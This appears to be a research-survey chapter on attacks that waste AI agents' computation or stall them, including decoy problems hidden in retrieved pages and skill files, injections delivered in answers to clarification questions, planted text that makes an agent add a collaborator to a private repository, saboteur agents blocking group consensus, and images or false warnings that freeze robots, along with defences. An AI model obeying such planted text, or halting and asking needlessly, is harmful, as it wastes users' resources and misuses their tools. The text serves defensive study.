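### Decoy problems in retrieved text

An attacker can also make a model waste computation on a single reply. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called reasoning tokens. Providers often hide these from the user but charge for them, so two identical answers can differ greatly in cost.

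Inputs designed to waste computation predate reasoning models. Sponge examples, which date from 2021, are optimised to make a neural network use more energy and take longer. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) summarises the original results, which included roughly 30-fold increases on language models. A single input also raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who controls part of a model's training can make it slow on every input. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that reasoning models give attackers much more scope because the length of their reasoning varies so widely.

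In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to text that a model retrieves. The attacker hides a decoy problem in a web page or document. When the model reads the page to answer a user's question, it solves the decoy in its hidden reasoning, then answers the question correctly.

Problems that people find easier can make better decoys. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a problem has many small steps they can check, because each error they find makes them try again. Most of the team's attacks use Markov decision processes, planning problems in which the model calculates the long-run value of each state by repeating arithmetic.

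An automated search then looks for versions of the decoy that produce longer reasoning. The attacker also has to give the model a plausible reason to solve the problem without mentioning it in the answer. One approach uses a general text that fits any page. The other connects the problem to the page's subject, so that solving it seems necessary to understand the rest.

Kumar and colleagues tested the general text on nine models and three datasets. FreshQA has questions about facts that may have changed, SQuAD has questions about a given passage, and MuSR has questions that require several steps of reasoning about a story. The table shows the results behind the paper's main figures.

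| Dataset | Model | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Increase | Accuracy, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times | 91%, 95% |
| SQuAD | o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 100%, 100% |
| MuSR (object placement) | o4-mini | 290 | 3,530 | 12 times | 54%, 46% |

The 46-fold increase is so large mostly because SQuAD questions normally need little reasoning. Under attack, the decoy determined how much o1 reasoned, whatever the user asked. The model wrote between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every set of questions, compared with 160 to 1,300 normally.

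Accuracy on FreshQA and SQuAD usually changed by five points or less. It sometimes fell further on the story problems, including a 14-point drop for Claude 3.7 on murder mysteries, so the attack can be visible in the answers.

### Successors and newer models

A 2026 revision of *OverThink* adds tests on coding agents, with the decoy placed in a repository or in a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a particular job. Poisoned skill files had the largest effect, multiplying reasoning tokens by 12.7 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, by 4.3 in Codex running GPT-5.4, and by 2.8 in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. All the finished programs passed their tests. Codex wrote only 795 reasoning tokens, but its other output rose from about 2,700 tokens to 9,900. Kumar and colleagues explain that agents created extra files to solve the decoys, so counting only reasoning tokens would miss much of the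 waste.

More capable models did not resist the attack better. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7. These are totals under attack, so they don't show that the decoy increased Fable 5's normal reasoning by a larger factor. According to Kumar and colleagues, Fable 5's tokens also cost over 16 times as much, so each successful decoy is far more expensive.

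Other attacks in 2026 extended the idea to agents that take many steps. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) first plants text that leads an agent to open the attacker's page. The page contains a hard problem and a standing instruction to reason at length. The instruction stays in the agent's history and slows its later steps. A shopping agent based on Llama-3.1-70B took 325 seconds instead of 30, but its purchases were just as accurate.

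Attackers got the agent to open the page more often when they had full access to the model. They succeeded in 89% to 95% of trials on two open models, but in 39% to 58% on two older commercial models that they could reach only through an API.

Two further attacks are delivered in the user's prompt. *Sponge Tool Attack* (2026) rewrites a prompt so that an agent uses its tools inefficiently, without changing the task's meaning. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) generates prompts that make models reason for six to seven times as long as ordinary questions do. Both attacks require some control over what the user submits, whereas a decoy on a web page can reach people the attacker has never dealt with.

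### Defences against decoys

Kumar and colleagues tried three prompt-injection detectors, and none flagged the decoys, which contain no forbidden content and don't look like attempts to hijack the agent.

They also used GPT-4o to filter each document for text relevant to the question. With the general decoy, reasoning stayed at about six times its normal length and accuracy fell from 60% to zero, so the filter seems to have removed the evidence but not the decoy. With decoys woven into the page, filtering returned reasoning to its normal length but halved accuracy, presumably because it removed useful text along with the decoys. Paraphrasing each document worked better. With the general decoy, it eliminated the extra reasoning and accuracy was 50%. With the woven decoys, a 1.5-fold increase in reasoning remained and accuracy was 40%.

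Kumar and colleagues also propose monitoring the hidden reasoning for work unrelated to the question, and setting a reasoning budget in advance based only on the user's question. The second idea is promising because an attacker who controls only a web page can't change the question. Li and colleagues considered reasoning budgets, relevance filters and monitoring for agents, and concluded that these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. An attack that adds a little work at each step is especially hard to tell apart from a difficult task.

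### Wasted effort and real doubt

A decoy wastes effort without making the agent less sure of its answer. Suppose the invoice agent has a lead of three for "genuine", which makes it 77% sure, and then opens a page that contains a Sudoku. Finding a puzzle on a supplier's website may be a reason for suspicion, but the puzzle's solution is the same whether the invoice is genuine or false. Solving it provides no evidence for either answer, so its value of information is zero.

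By contrast, a report that the supplier's bank details don't match lowers the lead to two and the agent's confidence to 69%. The agent will need about five more honest lookups, on average, to regain its earlier lead. Full information is now worth $31 instead of $23, so the agent has good reason to search for longer. If the report is false, the attacker has created real doubt, and the agent can't dismiss the report as irrelevant.

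Like the Sudoku, irrelevant search results don't change the lead. But they take the place of evidence the agent still needs, so it can't decide just by ignoring them. It has to try another source or accept that the search is failing.

Before starting on a problem, an agent can check whether any solution would change its decision, and skip the problem as a decoy if none would. If it fails to check, a limit on reasoning can reduce the wasted effort. When evidence conflicts, however, a limit only forces the agent to decide while still unsure. The agent instead has to compare the sources, find independent ones, or report that the question remains open.

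Resolving real conflicts between documents takes work. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) trains models to write a verdict on each document, identify the type of conflict and plan the answer before giving it. This made their output 4.6 to 8.6 times as long as that of models that answered directly, an increase comparable to what many decoys cause. A monitor that measures only the length of the reasoning would therefore flag careful work on a real conflict as readily as reasoning wasted on a decoy Sudoku, so it also has to check what the reasoning is about.

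## Requests for clarification

An agent with conflicting evidence can also ask the person it works for. An answer from someone who knows can settle in one step what might take dozens of lookups. But like any other observation, a question takes time and effort, and much of that is the user's.

### When a question is worth its price

The agent should ask if

expected result after the answer − expected result of deciding now > price of the question.

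The left-hand side is the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to statistical work of the 1950s and 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to language-model agents in *Value of Information*. In four test domains, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the cost of a question into the interruption, the time taken to answer and the delay while the agent waits. For the invoice, suppose these cost $3, $5 and $5, a total of $13, and the manager always knows whether an invoice is genuine. An agent with a lead of four is 84% sure, so the answer is worth about $16.50 and the agent should ask. At a lead of five, the answer is worth less than $12, so the agent should decide alone.

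The agent can often also look for the answer in its own records. In one example from Wang and colleagues, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. A search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1, and each period of delay costs 1. The person is available half the time. If interrupting the person costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If interrupting costs 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

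An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer. Asking few questions therefore doesn't prove that an agent is behaving well.

One person often oversees several agents, so one agent's question can also delay another's work. If two agents each need an answer and the person is available half the time, the agent served second waits two extra periods on average. A needless question about the invoice could therefore delay an unrelated purchase. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for competition for the person's time had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

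### A planted second policy

An attacker can make a question look more valuable than it is by planting false evidence. A single false report that lowers the agent's lead from five to four raises the value of an answer above $13, so the agent stops to ask. Contradictory requirements can be more effective, because they create a doubt that no evidence about the invoice will remove.

Suppose the agent has a lead of eight and is 96% sure that a small invoice is genuine. Full information about the invoice is worth only $4. Company policy lets the agent pay any invoice of up to $500 that matches an order, and this one does. But a document attached to the invoice contains a second "policy" requiring a signed delivery note for anything over $50. The agent notices the contradiction and asks the manager which policy applies.

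If the agent thinks each policy is equally likely to apply, and counts following the wrong one as a wrong decision, it will value the answer at $50. But the signed delivery note is already on file, so the agent would pay under either policy. The answer is worth nothing because it can't change the decision, yet the question still costs $13. The attachment could also cite more policies, each prompting another question, which is one reason to limit questions as well as steps.

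As with a decoy problem, the agent could have avoided the question by first checking whether any answer would change its decision.

That check isn't enough if the delivery note is missing, because the agent should then pay under one policy and hold the payment under the other. The agent also has to consider where the second policy came from. A supplier has no authority over its customer's payment rules, so the agent might estimate a 2% chance that the policy applies, which makes the answer worth about $2. If an attacker can edit the company's own policy folder, the policy is harder to dismiss, and asking may well be reasonable.

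### Needless and missing questions

Current agents ask questions they don't need to and fail to ask ones they should. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) tested nine models on 232 versions of office tasks, some with missing details, irrelevant material or contradictory statements. On the easier tasks, the models asked for almost nothing when their instructions were complete. When the instructions contained one to four contradictions, OpenAI's Astra requested one piece of information per contradiction on average, although only three tasks had four contradictions.

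Those contradictions mattered to the task, so Astra's requests for clarification were appropriate. But an attacker could exploit this behavior to delay Astra, since each planted contradiction could trigger another request. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged at most one request regardless of the number of contradictions, so it would be harder to delay this way. It also completed only about half of these tasks correctly, compared with about four-fifths for Astra.

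Agents asked unnecessary questions and also failed to ask necessary ones. Astra asked whether a credit had been confirmed when the task file already stated that it was in effect. GPT-5.5 wrongly ordered four camping pads without asking whether to count supplies that a friend had conditionally promised. Agents also sometimes succeeded by luck. On the easier tasks with imperfect instructions, 22.7% of successes relied on assumptions the agent hadn't confirmed.

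Even when agents ask questions, they often don't ask about what the request left out. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out computer tasks for simulated users who phrased their requests in different ways. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the performance it lost when users put requests in their own words.

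*iPrefBench* (2026) found that the best agent obtained just 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply. Adding a separate clarification phase raised that share and the success rate, but a smaller proportion of the questions were necessary. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so failing to notice ambiguity is only part of the problem.

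Asking better questions seems to help more than asking more questions. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to favour relevant questions that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also achieved more success with fewer questions, using a rule much like the one above. Counting questions would not capture this improvement, since *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods with similar rates of asking can differ substantially in how well they judge when a question is needed.

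### Attacks that provoke questions

No published experiment appears to have tested whether planted text can delay an agent by making it ask its user needless questions. The closest evidence is from two studies of theft and other harmful actions, which show that planted text can provoke questions.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes injected text that enters during one request and stays in the agent's conversation history, memory or reusable skills. During a later, unrelated request, the text leads the agent to ask the user for details needed for a harmful action. In one run, a user wanted a list of coffee shops. The agent first asked for the identifier of a private code repository and a collaborator's name, added the collaborator to the repository, and then returned the list.

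Across seven models, this attack succeeded in only 0.5% of runs when it had to work within a single request. When the text persisted, the attack succeeded in 26% to 39% of runs on average, depending on where the agent stored the text. The more relevant figure for a delay attack is 50.9%, the share of those runs in which agents obtained every detail the attack needed. A simulated user supplied the requested details, but real users might have refused or become suspicious.

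In *VortexPIA*, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2025) used planted data containing false memories to make models ask users for private information in batches. Judge models scored the replies on how many questions they contained, how sensitive the questions were, and how likely users were to answer. The attack scored 90.9% on Qwen2.5-72B and averaged 86% on two open-source applications.

An attacker who only wants to delay the agent should have an easier task, because the questions can be harmless and the answers don't need to reach anyone. No one has measured how many such questions an agent would ask in a row.

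### Injected text in the answer

Asking for clarification also gives an attacker another way to reach the agent. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured this risk with 728 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, an established test of prompt injection with simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tools.

For each pair, the researchers removed one essential detail from the user's request, such as a recipient or a date, that the agent couldn't find with its tools, so it had to ask. A simulated user supplied the detail, and in the attacked version the same reply contained the attacker's instruction. For comparison, the agent received the complete request and encountered the instruction in ordinary tool output.

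| Model | Asked when a detail was missing | Injections that succeeded in tool output | Injections that succeeded in the answer to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.6% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.5% | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 55.8% | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.9% | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 18.7% | 42.2% |
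| Kimi K2.5 | 54.0% | 11.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.2% | 41.9% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.7% | 65.4% | 77.3% |

The last column covers only the tasks on which each model asked for clarification, but the pattern was similar on the 68 tasks where all ten models asked. Nine models became clearly more vulnerable, including some that had looked almost immune. Claude Opus 4.7's resistance depends on how the harness delivers the answer. Its vulnerability barely changed when the answer arrived as the output of the question tool, but it followed the attacker's instruction 58.3% of the time when the same kind of text arrived as an ordinary user message after the question.

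The attack's success rate against o3 jumped to 34.0% mainly because the attacker put the instruction in the answer o3 had requested, not because o3 was in the middle of a clarification. When o3 had asked its question but the instruction appeared in ordinary tool output, the attack succeeded only 1.5% of the time.

Asking precise questions didn't prevent this. Judge models found that most of the agents asked for the right missing detail, yet many then followed the attacker's instruction as well as completing the user's task. Sehwag and colleagues' explanation is that an agent needs the reply it asked for and expects it to be relevant, so it often treats the extra instruction as part of the task. A precise question makes the agent more likely to get the right detail, but doesn't affect what else the reply contains.

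An attacker has several ways to get text into the reply. The user might look up the answer in a document the attacker has altered and paste in more than the agent needs. The agent might ask in a shared channel where other people or programs can respond. Software that assembles the reply might draw on an untrusted source. In the invoice case, the manager might open the supplier's attachment to compare the two policies and copy a passage from it. The attachment would then have caused the question and supplied part of the answer. *ASPI* did not test this combination, since the researchers created the ambiguity themselves.

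A detector that removed suspicious passages from the replies only reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini-3-Flash from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting the agent's tools reduced it to 23.9%. The detector also lowered the model's own success rate from 55.2% to 24.7% when it had to ask a question and nobody attacked it.

### The double cost of asking

The price of a question should therefore include the risk of injected text as well as the delay. Suppose one answer in ten carries an injection, and a successful injection costs the company $3,000 because it can make the agent misuse any of its tools. At the success rate *ASPI* measured for GPT-5.5, each question adds about $15 in expected losses, for a total price of $28. The invoice agent should then ask at a lead of two, where the answer is worth $31, but not at a lead of three, where it is worth $23. At Gemini-3-Flash's rate, the added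 loss is $107, which is more than any answer about the invoice could be worth.

Asking for clarification can hurt performance even without an attack. In *ASPI*, eight of the ten models completed a smaller share of tasks when they had to ask for a missing detail and received an honest answer than when they had the detail from the start. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 97.8% to 84.0%, although the second figure covers only the tasks on which it asked.

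### When asking is the safe choice

Many designers would tell an agent to ask whenever it is unsure, reasoning that a needless question does less harm than a wrong payment. This is good advice when the answer comes from an authenticated person and could change the action. If an invoice gives new bank details, waiting for a call to the supplier on a number already on file is far better than guessing, because the call could stop a fraudulent payment.

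The advice fails if either condition is missing. An answer that can't change the action delays the payment without making it safer. An answer from an unverified source may come from the attacker, so a reply to the address printed on the invoice proves very little.

Even an authenticated manager can pass on injected text without noticing. The agent can reduce that risk by asking the manager to choose between fixed options, such as "pay" or "hold", and having the harness discard everything else in the reply. Sehwag and colleagues note that extra content is easiest to filter when a question has one expected answer of a known type. A manager who has read a false document may still choose the wrong option, but the document's text never reaches the agent through the reply.

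## Groups that never agree and robots that freeze

A group of agents may talk until its time runs out without agreeing on an answer, and a robot may receive an instruction and not move. An attacker who is one of the participants can stall a group without corrupting a search result or a tool.

### Liveness and validity

Developers often give one problem to several agents, because agents that compare answers can catch each other's mistakes. The group then needs a rule for ending the discussion. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem, and *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists its three classical requirements. Validity means that any decision must be a value that a properly working participant proposed. Agreement means that no two such participants decide differently. Termination, the liveness requirement, means that every such participant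 eventually decides.

Suppose several agents must agree on the day to pay an invoice. If they settle on a day that only a saboteur proposed, the decision is invalid. If they are still discussing it at the end of the month, they have failed liveness but not the other two requirements, because they have decided nothing. The hard part is meeting all the requirements at once. Ruan and colleagues point out that agents could deliberate indefinitely if they did not have to terminate, and could simply output their first answers if there were no standard of validity.

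*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a 1985 proof that no deterministic protocol is certain to reach agreement if messages can take any length of time and even one participant may fail. The other participants can't tell whether that one has crashed or is just slow. This is a practical concern with language models. On competition mathematics, Ruan and colleagues found that the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. Real systems therefore assume some limit on delays.

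### Stalling without an attacker

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of language models on a very simple version of the problem. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent sends the others a proposal with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

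Of 600 games without hostile agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. A conventional program could reach agreement in two rounds by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

Warning the agents about attackers also made agreement less likely. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of games without a warning, but in 59.1% when its instructions mentioned that hostile agents might be present, although none were. Groups without the warning also converged in about half the time. But their instructions also stated that every agent was honest and encouraged the agents to trust each other, so this reassurance may account for part of the difference.

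Discussion can break up an existing agreement. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), agents answered 500 questions separately and had no majority answer on 0.4% of them. After one round of ordinary debate, that share rose to 15.2%. When each agent had to give a named ground for its claim, the share returned to 0.4%.

A group may also fail to settle because its measure of agreement is uninformative. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) used Wald's test to decide when three models should stop debating. After each round, a judge model scored how closely they agreed, and the test used that score as evidence of whether the debate had usefully converged. Debates on school mathematics lasted 1.01 rounds on average, but 99.5% of those on a set of multiple-choice questions ran to the eight-round limit, because the judge's scores were about the same whether the shared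 answer was right or wrong.

The invoice agent that read coin flips still reached a decision because it treated every flip as real evidence. But Morandi had first checked the judge's scores on 40 practice questions and found they had almost no value, so the test's running total hardly moved. Debates on the multiple-choice questions cost 2.1 times as much as debates fixed at five rounds and were about as accurate.

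Agents that share resources can stall without holding a vote. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic puzzle in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each waits for a second fork that never becomes free.

When all five agents acted at once without talking, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13.3%. One round of messages before each move barely helped Gemini, but three rounds eliminated the deadlocks. Telling odd- and even-numbered agents to pick up forks in opposite orders also eliminated them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of games even when the agents took turns, because it chose to wait so often that time ran out.

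### Why a vote to continue is cheap

Berdoz and colleagues then placed one to four hostile agents beside eight honest ones, all running Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent made the success rate collapse, although hostile agents had to send everyone the same message and could not forge or block other agents' messages. Most failed games timed out, and the groups seldom settled on a wrong value.

A saboteur can stall the group more easily than steer it. It has to persuade the honest agents to accept a false value before the group will adopt it, but to cause a timeout it only has to withhold its own vote to stop and keep a few honest agents from casting theirs. The table gives the number of votes needed when eight agents are honest and every hostile agent votes to continue.

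| Hostile agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 of 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 of 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 of 13 | Stopping is impossible |

With three or four hostile agents, one honest agent's doubt is enough to prolong the game. A hostile agent can create that doubt by reacting to earlier proposals and proposing a different number each round. It can also vote to continue without giving evidence, and that vote looks like ordinary caution.

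The honest agents' instructions may have made this easier. One line required all agents to propose the same number, although another required it only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line would wait for the saboteur to agree, much as the agent in the OverServe attack waited for a directory that never finished synchronising.

Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models from one family and one hostile strategy. They ran just 25 games per setting with hostile agents, so a true success rate of 50% could easily be measured as anywhere from 30% to 70%. The finding that hostile agents mainly cause timeouts is better supported than any particular rate.

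A trained saboteur can stall a group even if it has no vote itself. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, had three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B try to meet at one position on a line within ten rounds. The saboteur had practised against a model that imitated the honest agents, and its messages cut the success rate from 46% to 14%. In a debate over exam questions, a saboteur trained to argue for a wrong answer lowered accuracy from 69% to 25%. Existing defences against hostile participants did not stop these attacks, but training the honest agents on examples of them largely did.

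### Hostile leaders

Some protocols replace open discussion with a leader, who proposes an answer for the others to vote on. If the proposal wins too few votes, the group chooses another leader and starts again. A hostile leader can therefore waste its turn by proposing something that nobody would accept. Each wasted turn takes a lot of computation when every participant has to run a language model to judge the proposal.

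Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, simulated two such protocols in the worst case, where all the hostile leaders come first. In one, each leader could run up to three rounds of debate before being replaced. In both, the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of hostile leaders. A design without leaders took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were hostile.

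In the leaderless design, some agents write answers in parallel and others score all the answers at once. The group combines the scores with a geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to several scores at a time. A minority of evaluators can't move it far. In one example with eight honest evaluators, the group chose an honest agent's answer until there were seven hostile evaluators.

To cause the worst case, an attacker needs some control over the order of leaders, or the ability to compromise each one as its turn approaches. If a group of twelve with four hostile members picks leaders at random without repeats, an average of only 0.44 hostile leaders come before the first honest one. The delay is also finite because the group runs out of hostile leaders, whereas five saboteurs in the voting game could block a decision for as long as the game lasts.

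### How many hostile agents a group can tolerate

When every agent in a group can reach every other and messages arrive on time, an algorithm that guarantees agreement despite B hostile agents exists if and only if the group has at least 3B + 1 members. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states this limit from the classical theory.

Three agents are therefore too few to tolerate one saboteur. Suppose the second agent tells the first to pay the invoice, but the third reports that the second told it to hold the payment. Either the second agent gave the other two conflicting instructions, or the third is lying about what it heard. The first agent can't tell which without a fourth agent's report to compare.

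Eight honest agents satisfy the condition with up to three hostile ones. With four, the group has twelve agents but needs thirteen. So a suitable algorithm could have guaranteed agreement in the games with one to three saboteurs. But the theorem establishes only that such an algorithm exists, and language models that improvise a way to agree don't necessarily follow one.

Anand and Pappas tested whether a classical algorithm could help. Before each model makes its next proposal, a filter removes the B lowest and B highest numbers that model has received, where B is the number of hostile agents. Suppose seven agents, two of them hostile, propose 2, 17, 18, 18, 19, 20 and 49. The filter removes two numbers from each end, leaving 18, 18 and 19. It discards some honest proposals too, but no remaining number can lie outside the honest agents' range, because the filter removes as many numbers from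 each end as there are hostile agents.

The experiments used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B. In one set, with ten trials per setting, the honest agents reached agreement without the filter in 10% of trials when there were two hostile agents and 30% when there were four. With the filter, they agreed in every trial in both settings. The defender doesn't need to know the exact number of hostile agents. Removing six numbers from each end produced agreement in every trial with zero, two or four hostile agents, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% without the filter.

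The filter kept working beyond the theoretical limit, but mainly because the attack was easy to filter. The hostile agents had no information about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the range, where it removes numbers. A hostile agent that proposed numbers inside the honest agents' range could get past it. The filter also helped little in a densely connected network where each agent heard from only some of the others, because those groups already agreed most of the time without it.

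The experiment also did not test the easiest form of sabotage, which is voting to continue. Every game ran for a fixed number of rounds, with no vote on when to stop. Trimming extreme proposals would not prevent this, so a group that trims proposals and votes on when to stop would also need a stopping rule that hostile members can't block, such as a fixed last round.

Written answers have no highest or lowest value to remove. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each agent scores its own answer and the answers it receives. Among those that score below its own, the agent discards the worst, up to a limit, then revises its answer using the rest. An earlier method relied on each agent's self-reported confidence, which a hostile agent can exaggerate.

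In a test on competition mathematics, four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol worked alongside three hostile ones. After six rounds, the majority of honest agents had the right answer to 93.3% of problems, compared with 10.0% under the earlier method. But each honest agent had solved every problem before the discussion began, so even the better method left them slightly less accurate than if they had not talked. The agents could also check their own answers to these problems, which they couldn't do when choosing between payment dates. As in the previous experiment, the number of rounds was fixed, so the test measured accuracy and not liveness.

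### Images that freeze a robot

A robot can stall without any disagreement. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the carrot" and produces a sequence of codes for movements. One of the available codes ends the sequence or means "do nothing". If the model produces that code first, the robot doesn't move.

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered images so that the model would choose this code. It changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, using the model's own weights to calculate which changes would make freezing more likely. An attacker may not know what the user will ask for, so the altered image also has to work with instructions the attacker hasn't seen.

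The method therefore alternates between two steps. It first replaces words in a set of 20 instructions with synonyms, keeping the changes that make the robot less likely to freeze. It then adjusts the image until the robot freezes despite those harder instructions. The table shows how often different versions of the attack succeeded on instructions outside the set, averaged over four collections of simulated tasks.

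| How the image was altered | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Adjusted for one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| Adjusted for 20 varied instructions | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| Adjusted for 20 instructions reworded to resist freezing | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

The full method succeeded 76.2% of the time on average. Most of the improvement came from using many instructions, and the search for harder wordings mattered mainly for π0. On SpatialVLA, the attack almost never worked when pixels could change by only one brightness level, but it succeeded more than 95% of the time when the limit was eight.

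Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model's weights who could alter the image before the model received it. An outsider who could only place an object in front of the camera would have a harder task. They ran all the tests in simulation, so the success rates don't show how well the attack would survive changes in lighting or camera position.

### False alarms

An attacker without access to the model can stop a robot by feeding it false safety warnings. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, inserted short warnings of this kind into the speech transcript of a simulated home robot. When the robot's instructions described audio as trustworthy, the five most effective warnings halted it in an average of 67.6% of trials across four models.

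Two different warnings usually caused more halts than one warning repeated. GPT-5-Nano halted in 64.6% of trials after one warning, 69.4% after the same warning twice and 96.7% after two different warnings. The models seem to have treated the different warnings as independent evidence of danger, although both could have come from the same hidden loudspeaker.

Telling the robot to distrust audio cut Qwen3-VL's rate of complete stops from 84% to 10%, but in 88% of trials the model acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. Some of that behaviour came from the instruction itself, which often made the model stall even when there was no attack. The instruction also left all four models responding to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying the speaker before the transcript reaches the model, because a false alarm can use the same words as a real one.

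### Frozen or endlessly busy

Unlike an agent stuck gathering evidence, a frozen robot gathers none. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* puts attacks that deny action in a separate category from those that multiply computation, because denying action need not create extra work. A limit on steps or tokens would eventually stop the agent that keeps gathering, but a frozen robot may never reach the limit. Measuring step amplification would miss the attack for the same reason.

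The two failures also leave opposite signals in the log. An agent that searches forever keeps indicating that its task is unfinished. In SpatialVLA and π0, the code that freezes the robot normally marks the end of a movement sequence, so an operator may think the robot has finished or is on standby.

A searching agent may still find something that changes what it does. But a robot that doesn't move keeps the same view, so an altered image that freezes it can keep it frozen. An attack that causes a wrong movement is less stable, because the movement shifts the camera and can spoil the effect.

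To detect a frozen robot, a monitor outside the model has to compare the time since the robot's last useful movement with the time the task should need. A time limit would also end a stalled group discussion. In both cases the system then needs a safe default action, and staying still may not be safe for a vehicle in moving traffic.

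## Limits that cover the whole loop

Besides the time limit that ends a stalled discussion, an operator can set limits on an agent's turns, tokens, spending, retries and questions. An agent can stay within one of these limits while greatly exceeding another.

| Budget | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | A loop that keeps calling the model | One turn with many requests or a very long reply |
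| Tokens | Long replies, decoy problems and growing histories | Waiting, and tool calls that use no tokens |
| Time | Stalled groups, frozen robots and endless status checks | Many sub-agents spending at once |
| Money | A growing bill, including charges for paid tools | Delays that cost little |
| Retries | Repeated failures of the same step | Steps that succeed but achieve nothing |
| Questions | An agent that never stops asking | Every other kind of delay |

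A limit on turns is a poor substitute for a limit on tokens. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) studies ways to make automated scammers waste tokens. In one task, a model kept rewriting and criticising the same program, and each prompt included the earlier versions. Five rounds used about 7,000 tokens, but 50 rounds used 1.33 million.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of cost, because providers charge different rates for different kinds of tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent a budget of 5 million weighted tokens. Output counted twice as much as new input, and repeated input that the provider had stored counted a tenth as much as new input.

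A limit on how many questions an agent can ask has to apply to the whole task. The turn count in OpenAI's Agents SDK can't enforce this on its own, because it normally restarts when the user replies.

### Enforcement outside the model

A limit that exists only in the prompt is unreliable. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites evidence that models often exceed a tight token budget stated in their prompt. Anyone who plants text in the same prompt can also argue for an exception. A harness can enforce the limit without the model's cooperation by counting turns and refusing further calls once the limit is reached.

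The harness also has to check the budget before each call, because if it only adds up spending afterward, the last call can go over. Ye and Tan's monitor stopped one runaway agent at 56,000 tokens, although its budget was 40,000. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compared several kinds of limit under a cap of about half a cent. Step limits led to overshoots of up to 1,395% of the cap, and tools that tracked spending let through one call too many. The cap was so small that a few calls were enough to exceed it by a large percentage.

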